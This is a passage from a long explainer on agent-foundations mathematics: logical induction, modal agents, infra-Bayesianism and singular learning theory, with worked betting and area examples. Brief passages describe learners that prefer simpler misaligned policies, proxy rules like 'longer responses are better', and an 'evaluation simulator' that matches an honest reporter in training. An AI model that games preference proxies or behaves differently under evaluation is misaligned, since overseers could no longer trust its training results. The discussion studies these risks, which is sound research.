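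Researchers are also interested in Payor's lemma because it might work with probabilities. *Comparing Payor & Löb*, from November 2025, explains why Löb's theorem does not. A person can be confident that their beliefs about x are accurate while thinking that x is very unlikely, so trusting a belief no longer leads to holding it. The post adds that cooperation based on Löb's theorem can be fragile, since small differences in what participants can prove may decide whether it succeeds. The *Payor's Lemma* page on LessWrong, last edited in May 2026, still describes an extension to probabilities only as a possibility.

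### Betting on unproved mathematics

*Logical induction* is a more difficult result from the same tradition. It deals with uncertainty about facts that a reasoner could in principle calculate, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this uncertainty, because if the digit is a 7, that follows from the rules of arithmetic, and a perfect Bayesian reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2.

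*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's probabilities as market prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if false, and a probability of 30% means that traders can buy or sell the share for 30 cents. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trading strategy that a computer can run efficiently (in polynomial time) makes unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

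Suppose the reasoner keeps pricing "the next digit of π is a 7" at 50 cents. A trader could sell a share each time and pay out $1 on about one in ten, for an average profit of 40 cents a share. With small enough bets, the trader could keep this up forever at limited risk. A logical inductor must therefore learn to price these shares at about 10 cents, unless there is an efficient way to predict the digits.

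Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets this standard and show that the standard implies many other good properties. For example, the reasoner's beliefs become logically consistent in the limit, and the reasoner learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones. They call the algorithm impractical because it uses resources inefficiently and gives only weak guarantees about how quickly these properties emerge.

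A betting example is enough to convey the basic idea, as the hidden coins do in incentive analysis. But the proofs require computability, limits and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that suitable prices exist. Students often learn this theorem in a topology course. Soares's guide quotes Scott Garrabrant's advice to newcomers, which includes learning enough mathematics to understand all fixed-point theorems. The sentence S in the proof of Löb's theorem is also a fixed point, but of a different kind.

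### Choosing what to prove

In agent foundations, however, defining a problem may be harder than learning the textbook mathematics. Garrabrant and colleagues say that a major obstacle to studying logical uncertainty was that nobody knew what would count as a solution. Earlier researchers had listed properties that a good reasoner should have, and the main advance was to find one definition that implied many of them.

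Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, makes a similar point about the whole field. Its researchers use mathematics to understand agents but are "still working out what mathematical objects are the right ones", which Altair thinks makes the research harder. *Embedded Agency* distinguishes the engineering problem of building a learning agent that pursues goals in the real world from the problem of defining what that would mean. Progress on the second problem can be slow. *Comparing Payor & Löb* tries to turn Payor's lemma into a general method for making decisions, but leaves open what the method should be and whether it is even using the right analogy.

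No program, including FairBot and PrudentBot, is best in the sense of doing at least as well against every opponent as any other program would, because someone could always write an opponent that cooperates with everyone except that program. This remains true when the contest is limited to modal agents. For example, the modal agent TrollBot cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so it defects against PrudentBot, which sensibly defects against DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues left finding a useful definition of "best" as an open problem.

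Altair compares this work to Alan Turing's definition of computation, which came from thinking rather than experiment. A comment on Altair's post objects that computation may be unusual in having such a neat definition, and that without experiments researchers can't tell whether their definitions apply to real AI systems. Both could be right, since a definition can be mathematically fruitful without describing any system that people build.

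The point about definitions is convincing for people who want to extend the theory, but they still need the textbooks, because they have to work out what follows from a definition to find out whether it is any good. In incentive analysis, Carey and colleagues showed with one example about a chess program that value of control is a poor guide to behaviour. By contrast, it takes a proof in provability logic, which was too long for the paper, to show that a modal agent that defects against DefectBot can't reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot if the wait is long enough.

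## Infra-Bayesianism: betting against someone who can predict you

FairBot can read all of its opponent's code, but most agents have to deal with people, markets and machines that they can't model in such detail. Some of these may be able to model the agent. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who writes online as Diffractor, developed infra-Bayesianism for such agents. The basic idea is to replace a single probability distribution with a set of distributions, and to judge each option by the distribution in the set that is worst for it.

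### Bob bets and Ingrid declines

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* introduces the idea with a betting game. The game has two yes-or-no questions, and all four combinations of answers are equally likely. A powerful predictor called Omega picks one question and asks it. The player can bet on yes, bet on no, or decline. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1.

Bob is a Bayesian, so he describes his uncertainty with a single probability distribution. He has no idea what either answer is, and a bet looks to him like a coin toss at good odds:

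0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.05

Bob expects to gain 5 cents, so he bets. But Omega can predict both the answers and Bob's bets, and it picks the question accordingly. Suppose Bob would bet yes on either question.

| First answer | Second answer | Omega asks | Bob's result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yes | yes | either question | +1.10 |
| yes | no | the second | −1 |
| no | yes | the first | −1 |
| no | no | either question | −1 |

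Bob wins only if he is right on both questions, which happens a quarter of the time. His true expected result is 0.25 × 1.10 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.475, a loss of 47.5 cents a round. Any other pair of bets has the same expected loss.

A more suspicious distribution wouldn't help Bob. Once he hears the question, his distribution must give one of the two answers a probability of at least a half, so betting on that answer seems to be worth at least 5 cents. To decline, he would have to believe that the right answer depends on how he bets.

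Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, uses a set of distributions. The four combinations of answers are equally likely in every distribution, but the set covers every way Omega might pick the question. She scores each plan by its lowest expected payoff across the set. Betting on both questions scores −0.475, because Omega might pick as it does in the table. Betting on one question and declining the other scores −0.5, because Omega might ask the first question only when she would get it wrong. Declining both bets scores 0 under every distribution, so she declines both.

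Ingrid's set is a *credal set*, which means it is closed and convex. A convex set contains every weighted average of its members, and a closed set contains every distribution that its members approach as a limit. Requiring these properties doesn't change her decisions. For example, a plan's expected payoff under the average of two distributions is never lower than its expected payoff under the worse of the two.

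A learner can check the whole example in a spreadsheet. Omega has 2⁴ = 16 ways to assign a question to each combination of answers, and every distribution in the set is a weighted average of these 16 cases. Ingrid has three options for each of the two questions, so she has nine plans. That makes 144 expected payoffs, and the best plan is the one with the highest minimum payoff.

Ingrid would have another way to avoid losing money if she could toss a coin that Omega couldn't predict. If she bet yes on heads and no on tails, she would be right half the time whatever Omega asked, and would gain 5 cents a round on average. Diffractor and Vanessa, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, don't assume that agents have such a coin. They treat any random number generator as part of the environment, which may be able to read it or tamper with it.

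### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

In a *realizable* problem, where the learner's hypotheses include the true environment, a Bayesian learner's predictions eventually match what happens, as long as the learner keeps following the same policy. Without realizability, there is no such guarantee.

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* illustrates this with a learner who assumes that a coin has some fixed bias and regards every bias as equally likely. After each flip, the learner estimates the probability of heads as:

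(heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2)

If the coin has a fixed bias, the estimate converges to it. If the coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, the estimate converges to 1/2, which misses the pattern but is the best that any fixed bias can do. But suppose the coin lands heads once, then tails twice, then heads four times, then tails eight times, and so on. After 31 flips it has shown 21 heads, so the learner gives heads a probability of 22/33, or 2/3, just before 32 tails in a row. At the end of every run, the learner favors the wrong side for the next run, which is twice as long, so the estimate never settles.

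An agent in the real world can't avoid the problem by considering more hypotheses. The world contains the agent, so a complete model of the world would include a complete model of the agent, and the agent can't hold a complete model of itself. Likewise, if Omega has a perfect model of Bob, Bob can't have a perfect model of Omega, because that model would contain a perfect model of Bob.

One commenter on that introduction questions how much this matters, since a learner can sometimes identify a rule that it couldn't feasibly compute. Suppose an unknown rule labels each network of points with either the size of its largest group in which every point is connected to every other, or the size of its largest group in which no two points are connected. Both numbers are very hard to compute for large networks. But a learner that can choose the network can tell the rules apart by submitting one in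 which all the points are connected to each other. The first rule would label it with its number of points, and the second would label it 1. The person who replied accepts the example but calls such cases rare, and says it is implausible that anyone could write down a learnable set of hypotheses that includes an exact description of the universe.

*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes the same difficulty in games. Alice and Bob each assume that the other is using a strategy from some known class. A strategy that does well against every strategy in the class may not belong to it. If Alice's strategy is in the class and Bob's has to be outside it, Alice's assumption about Bob is false.

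Credal sets help because they let a hypothesis leave some things unspecified. Diffractor and Vanessa give the example of a sequence of bits in which every other bit is 0. The matching credal set contains every distribution with that property, however complicated the remaining bits are. An agent that learns this hypothesis can be sure of guessing at least half the bits correctly, even if no computer could predict the rest.

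### Why a prior over credal sets is not plain pessimism

An agent that assumed the worst about everything would be too cautious to act. Infra-Bayesian agents avoid this because they can assign ordinary probabilities to different credal sets and apply the worst-case rule only within each one.

Suppose Ingrid thinks that a coin toss probably picks the question, but that Omega might. If the probability of Omega is *p*, then betting on both questions scores:

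(1 − *p*) × 0.05 + *p* × (−0.475)

This is positive when *p* is below about 9.5%, so Ingrid bets if she thinks there is a 5% chance that Omega is picking and declines if she thinks the chance is 20%.

Some disasters don't affect an infra-Bayesian gambler's decisions. In the discussion under Diffractor and Vanessa's introduction, a reader worries about a gambler who might be killed by a meteor at any moment. Suppose the gambler gives 95% to an ordinary game and 5% to a hypothesis in which anything could happen, including the meteor. The worst case under the second hypothesis is the same whatever the gambler does, so it lowers every action's score by the same amount, and the gambler plays as if the meteor didn't exist. A gambler who refused to assign the meteor a probability might spend the time saying goodbye to people instead.

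The designer therefore has to decide which uncertainties get a probability. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, measured how much reward an agent can lose because of this decision. Their agents chose repeatedly between two options, one with a 0.3 probability of giving a reward of 1 and the other with a 0.7 probability, without knowing which was which. In risky worlds, the better option also had some chance of losing 1,000. The Bayesian agents assigned a probability to being in a risky world, and the infra-Bayesian agent did not.

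| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Median regret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian expecting 99% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian expecting 1% | 609.6 |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian expecting 1% | 0.4 |

Regret here is how far the agent falls short of the best policy for the world it is in. The infra-Bayesian agent did much better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with the right prior. In mostly safe worlds, its caution gave it about a hundred times the regret of the Bayesian with the right prior.

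Infra-Bayesian learning theory uses a more lenient kind of regret. Kosoy and Pathak define it over *T* rounds as:

regret = *T* × *V*\* − expected total reward

*V*\* is the highest average payoff per round that an agent could guarantee itself if it knew the true credal sets but not which distributions an adversary would pick from them. In the betting game, *V*\* is 5 cents if a coin toss picks the question and 0 if Omega does.

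A good learner has low regret under every hypothesis, without knowing in advance which is true. Suppose Ingrid plays many rounds with new questions each time. She could bet yes every round and stop for good once she is $100 down. Omega could cost her at most $101, however long the game lasted. If a coin toss picked the questions, she would have about a 1 in 9,000 chance of ever falling $100 behind, so she would almost certainly keep gaining 5 cents a round on average. For a longer game she could raise the limit, and her regret per round would shrink towards zero whether Omega or the coin picked the questions.

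### Why sets of distributions are not enough

The theory becomes harder when an agent has to revise its beliefs partway through. Diffractor and Vanessa explain why using the example of an agent that sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". The agent could be in either of two environments, and it doesn't assign probabilities to them. In COPY, it earns 1 for naming the side showing and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 if the coin shows tails, whatever it says. If the coin shows heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

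The agent should say "tails" when the coin shows tails, because this helps in COPY and does no harm in REVERSE HEADS. The table gives the expected reward, before the toss, of the agent's two possible plans for when the coin shows heads.

| Plan if the coin shows heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| say "heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

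The agent should plan to say "tails". Suppose the coin shows heads, and the agent updates each environment separately by discarding the tails case. Saying "heads" then earns 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" earns 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. The worst case is 0 either way, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan.

The solution is for the agent to remember how much the discarded tails case contributed to the expected reward, which was 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. If the agent keeps those amounts and still weights the heads case by its probability of one half, it gets the original table back and says "tails".

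Each member of the set therefore needs two numbers as well as a probability distribution. The result is an *a-measure*, which assigns a reward *f* the value:

λ × E[*f*] + *b*

The scale λ is the weight of the remaining cases, and the offset *b* is the value of the cases the agent has ruled out. An *infradistribution* is a set of such objects that meets several further conditions. Diffractor and Vanessa's version allows negative weights if the offset is large enough to compensate. They compare the negative weights to negative probabilities in quantum mechanics, which appear in intermediate steps but not in final results.

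Predictors that respond to an agent's whole policy require another technique, the *Nirvana trick*. The theorist writes down one environment for each policy the predictor might expect, and adds a rule that the agent gets an enormous reward if it ever departs from that policy. Because the agent judges each policy by its worst case, and the reward keeps an environment with a wrong prediction from being the worst case, the agent plans as if the predictor were right. This lets the theory handle problems in which the prediction comes before the decision, which are awkward to draw as causal diagrams.

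### The price of infinite histories

With finitely many outcomes, none of this needs advanced mathematics. The betting game has four combinations of answers and two questions, so a distribution over its outcomes is a list of eight numbers. In *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped*, adamShimi (2021) points out that if we consider only histories up to a fixed length, the theory's objects become points in ordinary space and the subject reduces to linear algebra.

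But the general theory covers agents that may act forever, so it needs distributions over infinite histories. "Closed" is then harder to define, because it depends on what it means for one distribution to be near another. Suppose two environments behave identically for a million steps and then diverge completely. By one standard measure, the total variation distance, they are as far apart as possible. In the *weak topology*, which the theory uses instead, they are close. This suits a learner that can only hope to be right for longer and longer stretches.

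The first technical post in Diffractor and Vanessa's sequence assumes readers know topology and linear algebra. It explains functional analysis, which extends linear algebra to infinite-dimensional spaces, as it goes along, and warns that the proofs are hard. Readers need this graduate-level mathematics just to follow the definitions. In incentive analysis, by contrast, even the longest completeness proofs use finite diagrams and strings of bits.

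### Five years of easier versions

The sequence appeared in August 2020 with a warning that it had "the math textbook issue", meaning that it introduced too many new concepts, each built on the last, to learn in one sitting. Diffractor and Vanessa offered a group reading on Discord where they would answer questions. One commenter called the sequence their favourite agent foundations work of 2020, "without actually understanding it".

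People disagreed about why it was so hard. adamShimi thought both authors were very good at giving intuitions, and blamed "the sheer complexity of the theory" and connections to earlier research that they mentioned only briefly or not at all. adamShimi's own guide requires two hours to an afternoon of careful reading and doesn't explain every proof. Two months later, AXRP interviewed Kosoy to make the ideas easier to understand, though the interviewer offered the episode as context for the sequence, not a replacement.

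In 2022 Diffractor tried teaching the theory through exercises instead. *Infra-Exercises, Part 1* says that reading the posts is a poor way to learn to prove things, so it gives readers problems that lead them to invent the basic theory themselves. Jack Parker, Connall Garrod and Thomas Larsen added definitions, proof sketches and commentary. Several readers posted solutions, and one worked through the sheet as far as the introduction of a-measures. Another warned that people without a mathematics background might get stuck, or think they had proved something when they hadn't. A video series for beginners followed in September.

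*$500 Bounty/Contest*, a prize announcement from March 2023, blamed the presentation. It argued that infra-Bayesianism is just a two-player game in which the agent picks a policy and an adversary picks the worst environment, and that its inventors had rederived a lot of game theory in "unnecessarily-abstract" language. Convexity has a simple meaning in this game, because an adversary that can choose either of two environments can also toss a coin to choose between them. According to a commenter, Kosoy had agreed in conversation that the game-theoretic view basically works.

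The prize, which other readers raised from $500 to $1,480, was for translating the main definitions and results into game theory. No entry did exactly that. In May the organiser awarded three-quarters of the money to a plain-language explanation that gave them a decent intuitive grasp of what the theory does and why. The explanation contained no mathematics and didn't connect the ideas to the formal definitions.

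More rewrites followed. One, about 12,000 words long, replaced much of the original notation but still required basic topology and a little measure theory. Another was meant to be at the level of a high school probability class and included exercises with answers.

Diffractor and Vanessa later added a note to their introduction saying that they no longer recommend the sequence to newcomers. They say that its notation is obsolete and that it isn't optimised for teaching, although it contains some results that appear nowhere else. They instead recommend *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, Brittany Gelb's 2025 sequence. Gelb begins with the betting game, covers ordinary reinforcement learning in the second part, and then uses only credal sets "for mathematical simplicity" until the fifth and last part. One reader called the opening post the best explanation of the subject they had seen.

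### How much of the difficulty was exposition

Much of the difficulty of learning infra-Bayesianism came from how it was explained, at least for people who want to use the basic ideas. The betting game needs only averages and a list of cases, arguably less than a learner needs for d-separation. Yet the game-like explanation that won the prize came almost three years after the first sequence, and Gelb's introduction came two years after that.

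The theory was also harder to learn at first because its inventors were still working it out. Diffractor later commented that the Nirvana trick had gone from a "weird hack that happens to work" to a natural consequence of a more elegant version of the mathematics, and that much of the other material would also be easier to explain from scratch. Nobody had found that version in 2020, so clearer writing alone couldn't have made the same improvement then.

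The rewrites have done less to make the general theory easy to check. Those that avoid advanced mathematics also leave out the proofs, and readers still need topology to follow Gelb's sequence. Gelb also has to go beyond credal sets to treat problems in which a predictor responds to the agent's policy. Such problems were one of the original reasons for developing the theory, and a reader who stops at credal sets won't learn how it handles them.

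The game-theory translation explains the worst-case rule well, but it leaves out a learning problem. Both sides in an ordinary two-player game know the rules, while an infra-Bayesian learner has to discover what constrains its adversary. Much of the difficult mathematics is in proving that it can do so without losing too much while it learns.

Kosoy and Pathak's new result shows how hard that can be even with credal sets alone. In each round, their learner picks an action, an adversary picks any distribution from the credal set for that action, and the learner sees an outcome drawn from that distribution. The learner doesn't know the credal sets, only that each one fixes the average outcome through some unknown linear equations. They prove that an efficient algorithm can keep regret over *T* rounds roughly proportional to √*T*, so regret grows only about tenfold when the game is 100 times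 longer.

They introduce the method with a simpler, slower learner, which repeats one action for a block of rounds and averages the outcomes to reduce noise. It represents what it has learned about the adversary by an ellipsoid, a stretched ball in a finite-dimensional space, and enlarges the ellipsoid whenever an average falls outside it. It then picks the action with the best worst case among the outcomes the ellipsoid allows. Each enlargement increases the volume by at least a constant factor, so there can't be many.

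A reader needs to know matrices, probability bounds and some complexity theory to check this argument. The weak topology appears in the definition of a credal set, but the learner works with averages in ordinary space. The proof is research-level, but its prerequisites are closer to those of an advanced undergraduate course than the 2020 sequence's are. The simplified problem is hard to extend, since Kosoy and Pathak also show that several small generalisations of it are NP-hard, which means that an efficient algorithm for them almost certainly doesn't exist.

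Newcomers can also contribute if they restrict the problem enough. Aryal and colleagues, a group of fourteen with a mentor, built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent. It uses a-measures and the full update rule. It only handles decisions with finitely many outcomes, so the program can store each infinite set by its corners, much like the 16 cases in Ingrid's game. They left multi-step decisions to future work.

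## Singular learning theory: measuring the complexity of a two-parameter model

Singular learning theory measures how complex a model is when many settings of its parameters do the same thing. This happens in neural networks. For example, if a network multiplies one weight by another that is zero, changing the first weight has no effect on the output. The theory's main measure is the *learning coefficient*, written λ (unrelated to the scale λ in infra-Bayesianism). In easy cases, a student can find it by calculating an area.

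### The same number of parameters, but different complexity

Suppose two models each have two parameters, *a* and *b*, that range from 0 to 1. The inputs *x* and *z* are independent random numbers with an average of 0 and an average square of 1.

- The *sum model* predicts *ax* + *bz*.
- The *product model* predicts *abx*.

Suppose the correct prediction is always 0. The average squared error is then *a*² + *b*² for the sum model and *a*²*b*² for the product model. To find the learning coefficient, we measure how much of the square of possible settings has an error below some small tolerance ε.

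For the sum model, these settings form a quarter of a disc with radius √ε, so their area is πε/4. For the product model, the error is below ε when *ab* is below √ε. If *a* is less than √ε, any *b* will do, which gives a strip of area √ε. If *a* is larger, *b* has to be below √ε/*a*, and integrating this from *a* = √ε to *a* = 1 adds √ε × ½ ln(1/ε). The total area is:

√ε × (1 + ½ ln(1/ε))

| Tolerance ε | Area for the sum model | Area for the product model | Ratio |
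| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.0079 | 0.33 | 42 |
| 0.0001 | 0.000079 | 0.056 | about 710 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00000079 | 0.0079 | about 10,000 |

Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, gives a general law for this area, or volume if the model has more parameters. As ε shrinks, the volume becomes proportional to:

ε^λ × (ln(1/ε))^(*m* − 1)

The learning coefficient λ is the exponent of ε, and the whole number *m* is the *multiplicity*. The sum model has λ = 1 and *m* = 1, and the product model has λ = ½ and *m* = 2. A *regular* model has a single best setting, and its error curves upwards in every direction from that setting. In such a model, λ is half the number of parameters. The sum model is regular, but the product model is *singular* because its error is zero whenever *a* or *b* is zero.

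The logarithm comes from the point where the lines *a* = 0 and *b* = 0 cross. If the correct prediction were *x*/4, the best settings would form one smooth curve, *ab* = ¼. The coefficient would still be ½, but *m* would be 1, so the logarithm would disappear.

The product model counts as simpler because its parameters need less precision. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) interprets λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify the parameters when halving an already small error. That is one bit for the sum model and about half a bit for the product model. A model that is simple in this sense can still have a long formula or be hard for a person to understand.

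### What the coefficient does in the free energy formula

A Bayesian can compare models by their *marginal likelihood*, the probability that each one gives to the observed data, averaged over all its parameter settings. The *free energy* F is minus the logarithm of that probability, so lower is better. Watanabe's formula for *n* observations, without the terms that stay bounded as *n* grows, is:

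F ≈ *nL* + λ ln *n* − (*m* − 1) ln ln *n*

Here *L* is the average loss per observation at the best setting. The first term measures how badly the model fits, and the second is a penalty for complexity. For regular models, this is the penalty in the Bayesian information criterion, a standard formula for choosing between statistical models.

With *n* observations, it is hard to distinguish the best setting from one whose error is below about 1/*n*. Such settings occupy a share of the total area that is roughly *n*^(−λ), and minus the logarithm of that share is the penalty, λ ln *n*. With 10,000 observations, this area is about 710 times larger for the product model than for the sum model. If both models fit equally well, the product model's marginal likelihood is several hundred times higher.

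The formula also applies to different solutions within one network. Suppose an accurate solution has a loss that is 0.01 lower per observation than a simple solution's, but its coefficient is 10 higher (the figures are invented). With 5,000 observations, the accurate solution gains 50 from its better fit but loses 10 × ln 5,000, or about 85, to its extra complexity. The *posterior*, the Bayesian's probabilities after seeing the data, is therefore higher for the simple solution. With 20,000 observations, the gain is 200 and the loss is about 99, so the posterior is higher for the accurate one. The two are about equally probable at 9,100 observations.

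This trade-off could matter for alignment. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) uses it to argue that a learner with limited data may prefer a misaligned policy to the optimal, aligned one if the misaligned policy is sufficiently simpler. It similarly argues that a model trained to predict human preferences may learn a crude rule, such as "longer responses are better", if that rule predicts those preferences nearly as well as real quality does.

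When two solutions have equal loss, only their complexity terms differ, and according to *Patterning* (2026) the learning coefficient then determines which one the posterior favours. The honest weather reporter and the evaluation simulator earned the same rewards in training, so this applies to them, and an incentive diagram cannot distinguish them. The free energy formula could in principle, but we would first need to know which reporter has the lower coefficient.

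### Where the easy calculation ends

Two rules from Watanabe give the coefficients of both models above. If two errors depend on separate parameters, the coefficient of their sum is the sum of their coefficients, and the coefficient of their product is the smaller of the two. The error *a*² has a coefficient of ½, since *a*² is below ε when |*a*| is below √ε. The sum model therefore has a coefficient of ½ + ½ = 1, and the product model has a coefficient of ½.

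These rules don't apply directly when the parameters are tangled together. Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026), in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, study small networks with two parameters, which can now be negative. For the smallest of these networks, the error near zero behaves like:

(*a* + *b*)² + 2*a*⁴ + *b*⁴

The fourth powers affect the coefficient even though they are tiny when *a* and *b* are small, because (*a* + *b*)² is zero all along the line *b* = −*a*, where the fourth powers are the whole error. If we replace *b* with *s* = *a* + *b*, the error behaves like *s*² + *a*⁴. The *s*² term contributes ½ to the coefficient and the *a*⁴ term contributes ¼, for a total of ¾. Dropping the fourth powers would leave only a single square and give ½.

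Finding the right change of variables is the hard part. Heisuke Hironaka's 1964 theorem on *resolution of singularities* guarantees that one exists for any *analytic* error, meaning one that equals a power series near each point. In the new variables, the error is locally a product of powers. We can see how this works with the sum model. On the half of the square where *b* is at most *a*, let *a* = *u* and *b* = *uv*. Then:

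*a*² + *b*² = *u*²(1 + *v*²)

The factor 1 + *v*² is never zero, so it doesn't affect the coefficient. The change of variables turns a small area *da db* into *u du dv*, which adds one power of *u*. Watanabe's rule is to add 1 to this power and divide by the power of *u* in the error, which gives (1 + 1)/2 = 1, as before. With several variables, the coefficient is the smallest of these ratios.

Hironaka's theorem doesn't make the calculation practical. Even for polynomials in two variables, a method based on Varchenko's 1976 work could run forever, because the change of variables may be a series with infinitely many terms. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues prove that finitely many terms are always enough. To their knowledge, their algorithm is the first to find the exact coefficient for every such polynomial, and it appeared only in August 2026.

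### From algebraic geometry back to statistics

Once the error is a product of powers, Watanabe's route continues with a *zeta function*, which is the average of the error raised to a power *w*. For the product model:

ζ(*w*) = ∫∫ (*a*²*b*²)^*w* *da db* = 1/(2*w* + 1)²

This is infinite at *w* = −½, and the factor 2*w* + 1 appears twice in the denominator. The largest value of *w* at which a zeta function becomes infinite is −λ, and the number of repeated factors there is *m*, so we again get λ = ½ and *m* = 2. A transform from complex analysis then turns this into the volume law. *Overview of Singular Learning Theory* lists six equivalent definitions of the coefficient, including those based on volumes, zeta functions and resolution. A learner can therefore start with areas and learn the others later.

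The remaining difficulty is that a learner has only a finite sample, so the measured error is noisy. To control the noise, Watanabe divides it by the square root of the true error. At a perfect setting this ratio is 0/0. In the sum model, the noise from one observation is roughly proportional to *ax* + *bz*, so the ratio behaves like:

(*ax* + *bz*)/√(*a*² + *b*²)

This approaches different values as *a* and *b* go to zero from different directions. But in the new variables, *u* cancels, leaving (*x* + *vz*)/√(1 + *v*²), which is defined even at *u* = 0 because *v* gives the direction. Resolution therefore fixes the noise problem as well as the volume problem. *Empirical process theory*, which studies how random functions behave as samples grow, shows that the total noise approaches a well-understood random function. The free energy formula follows from this.

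For these two models, each step is manageable with some calculus. The general proof has to carry out the same steps for every analytic error, with any number of parameters and any kind of singularity.

### Estimating the coefficient of a trained network

Practitioners estimate the coefficients of most networks because few can be calculated exactly. They use the *local learning coefficient*, which Lau and colleagues introduced to measure the volume of low-loss settings around one trained network instead of across the whole parameter space. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, explains that a low value means more nearby settings reach a similarly low loss.

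The estimator doesn't measure the volume directly. It works as follows:

1. Start with a trained network and record its average loss on *n* training examples.
2. Keep taking small training steps, but add random noise to each and pull the weights gently back towards where they started.
3. Average the loss over the settings visited, and subtract the starting loss.
4. Multiply this rise in loss by *n*/ln *n*.

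If many nearby settings work almost as well, the noise does little harm and the estimate is low. The sampling method in step 2, *stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics*, uses a small batch of examples at each step, so Lau and colleagues could apply it to networks with up to 100 million parameters.

The two small models are a useful test. Suppose *n* is 10,000, the sampler works perfectly and nothing pulls the weights back. For the sum model, the loss rises by an average of 1/1,086. Multiplying this by *n*/ln *n*, which is 1,086, gives the correct estimate of 1. For the product model, the estimate is about 0.39 instead of 0.5. The logarithm in the volume law causes this error, which shrinks so slowly that even with a trillion examples the estimate would only reach about 0.46.

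The sampler also needs tuning. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) reports that keeping the sampler close to the trained network reduces bias but also limits exploration, which makes the estimate noisier. If the sampler is constrained too loosely, it may move to a different solution. Sampling can also be slow. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) reports that these estimators take many passes through the data to settle.

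### A test against exact answers

Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues used their exact algorithm to check the estimator. Each of their networks has two parameters and uses the same small matrix of weights in every layer, raising the results to a fixed power between layers. They varied the number of layers from one to five and the power from two to four. They ran the sampler five times on each network, for 10,000 steps per run, with the same settings throughout. The table gives the results for networks that square the numbers between layers.

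| Layers | Exact coefficient | Estimate | Relative error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.677 | 9.7% |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.154 | 38.4% |
| 3 | 0.107 | 0.038 | 64.5% |
| 4 | 0.050 | 0.014 | 72.0% |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.006 | 75.2% |

Every estimate in the study was too low. The relative errors grow with depth partly because the true values shrink, and the absolute error is smaller at five layers than at one. The estimates put the networks in the right order by depth, but not in every comparison. With two layers, the network that uses cubes has a higher exact coefficient than the one that uses fourth powers (0.188 against 0.150) but a lower estimate (0.081 against 0.093).

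For the networks in the table, the exact method took between 0.05 and 220 seconds, while sampling took seven to ten minutes on a different computer. On three of the larger networks, the exact algorithm didn't finish within an hour and the sampler became numerically unstable.

The 2026 test shows that a user can run standard software and get a plausible number that is wrong by a factor of four. The errors may be smaller when someone tunes the estimator. Lau and colleagues found that estimates closely matched the exact coefficients in *deep linear networks*, which only multiply matrices and are among the few large networks where those coefficients are known.

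The true coefficients of language models are unknown, so researchers have to check their estimates indirectly. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) did this with the Pythia language models, which have up to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the estimates with how far they could compress the models before the loss rose too much. Models with higher estimates tended to be less compressible. When they compressed the models by storing each weight with fewer bits, the relationship was close to linear over much of training. This suggests the estimates are useful for comparing models, even if the individual values are inaccurate.

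### Does real training behave like a Bayesian?

A serious objection to using the theory for alignment is that its free energy formula describes a Bayesian posterior, which takes every parameter setting into account. Engineers train networks by gradient descent, which follows one path through the settings and may never come near the solution that the posterior favours. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) concedes that there is little reason in advance to expect such methods to prefer singular solutions. If they don't, a developer can't use the theory to predict whether training will produce an honest system.

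The same paper offers a partial reply. It studies training with added noise, including the method that the estimator uses, after the learner has reached the settings with the lowest loss. These settings may form pieces of different dimensions, such as a line that runs into a plane. The paper finds that the noise pulls the learner from lower-dimensional pieces towards higher-dimensional ones, which are more singular, and that the pull grows without limit as the learner approaches them. The learner therefore drifts towards the kind of solution to which the posterior gives more weight, without any Bayesian reasoning.

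Experiments give some further support. Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier with different learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of momentum. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum were associated with lower estimated coefficients and better accuracy on new images, even though the training loss reached zero in most cases.

The reply covers only part of the objection. The Langevin result requires an analytic loss, which excludes networks with the popular ReLU activation. The classifier experiment shows a tendency towards simpler solutions but doesn't test whether the free energy formula predicts which solution training finds. Watanabe's formula also assumes independent observations, and it may fail for singular models when the truth is not among the hypotheses, which is the problem infra-Bayesianism tries to solve.

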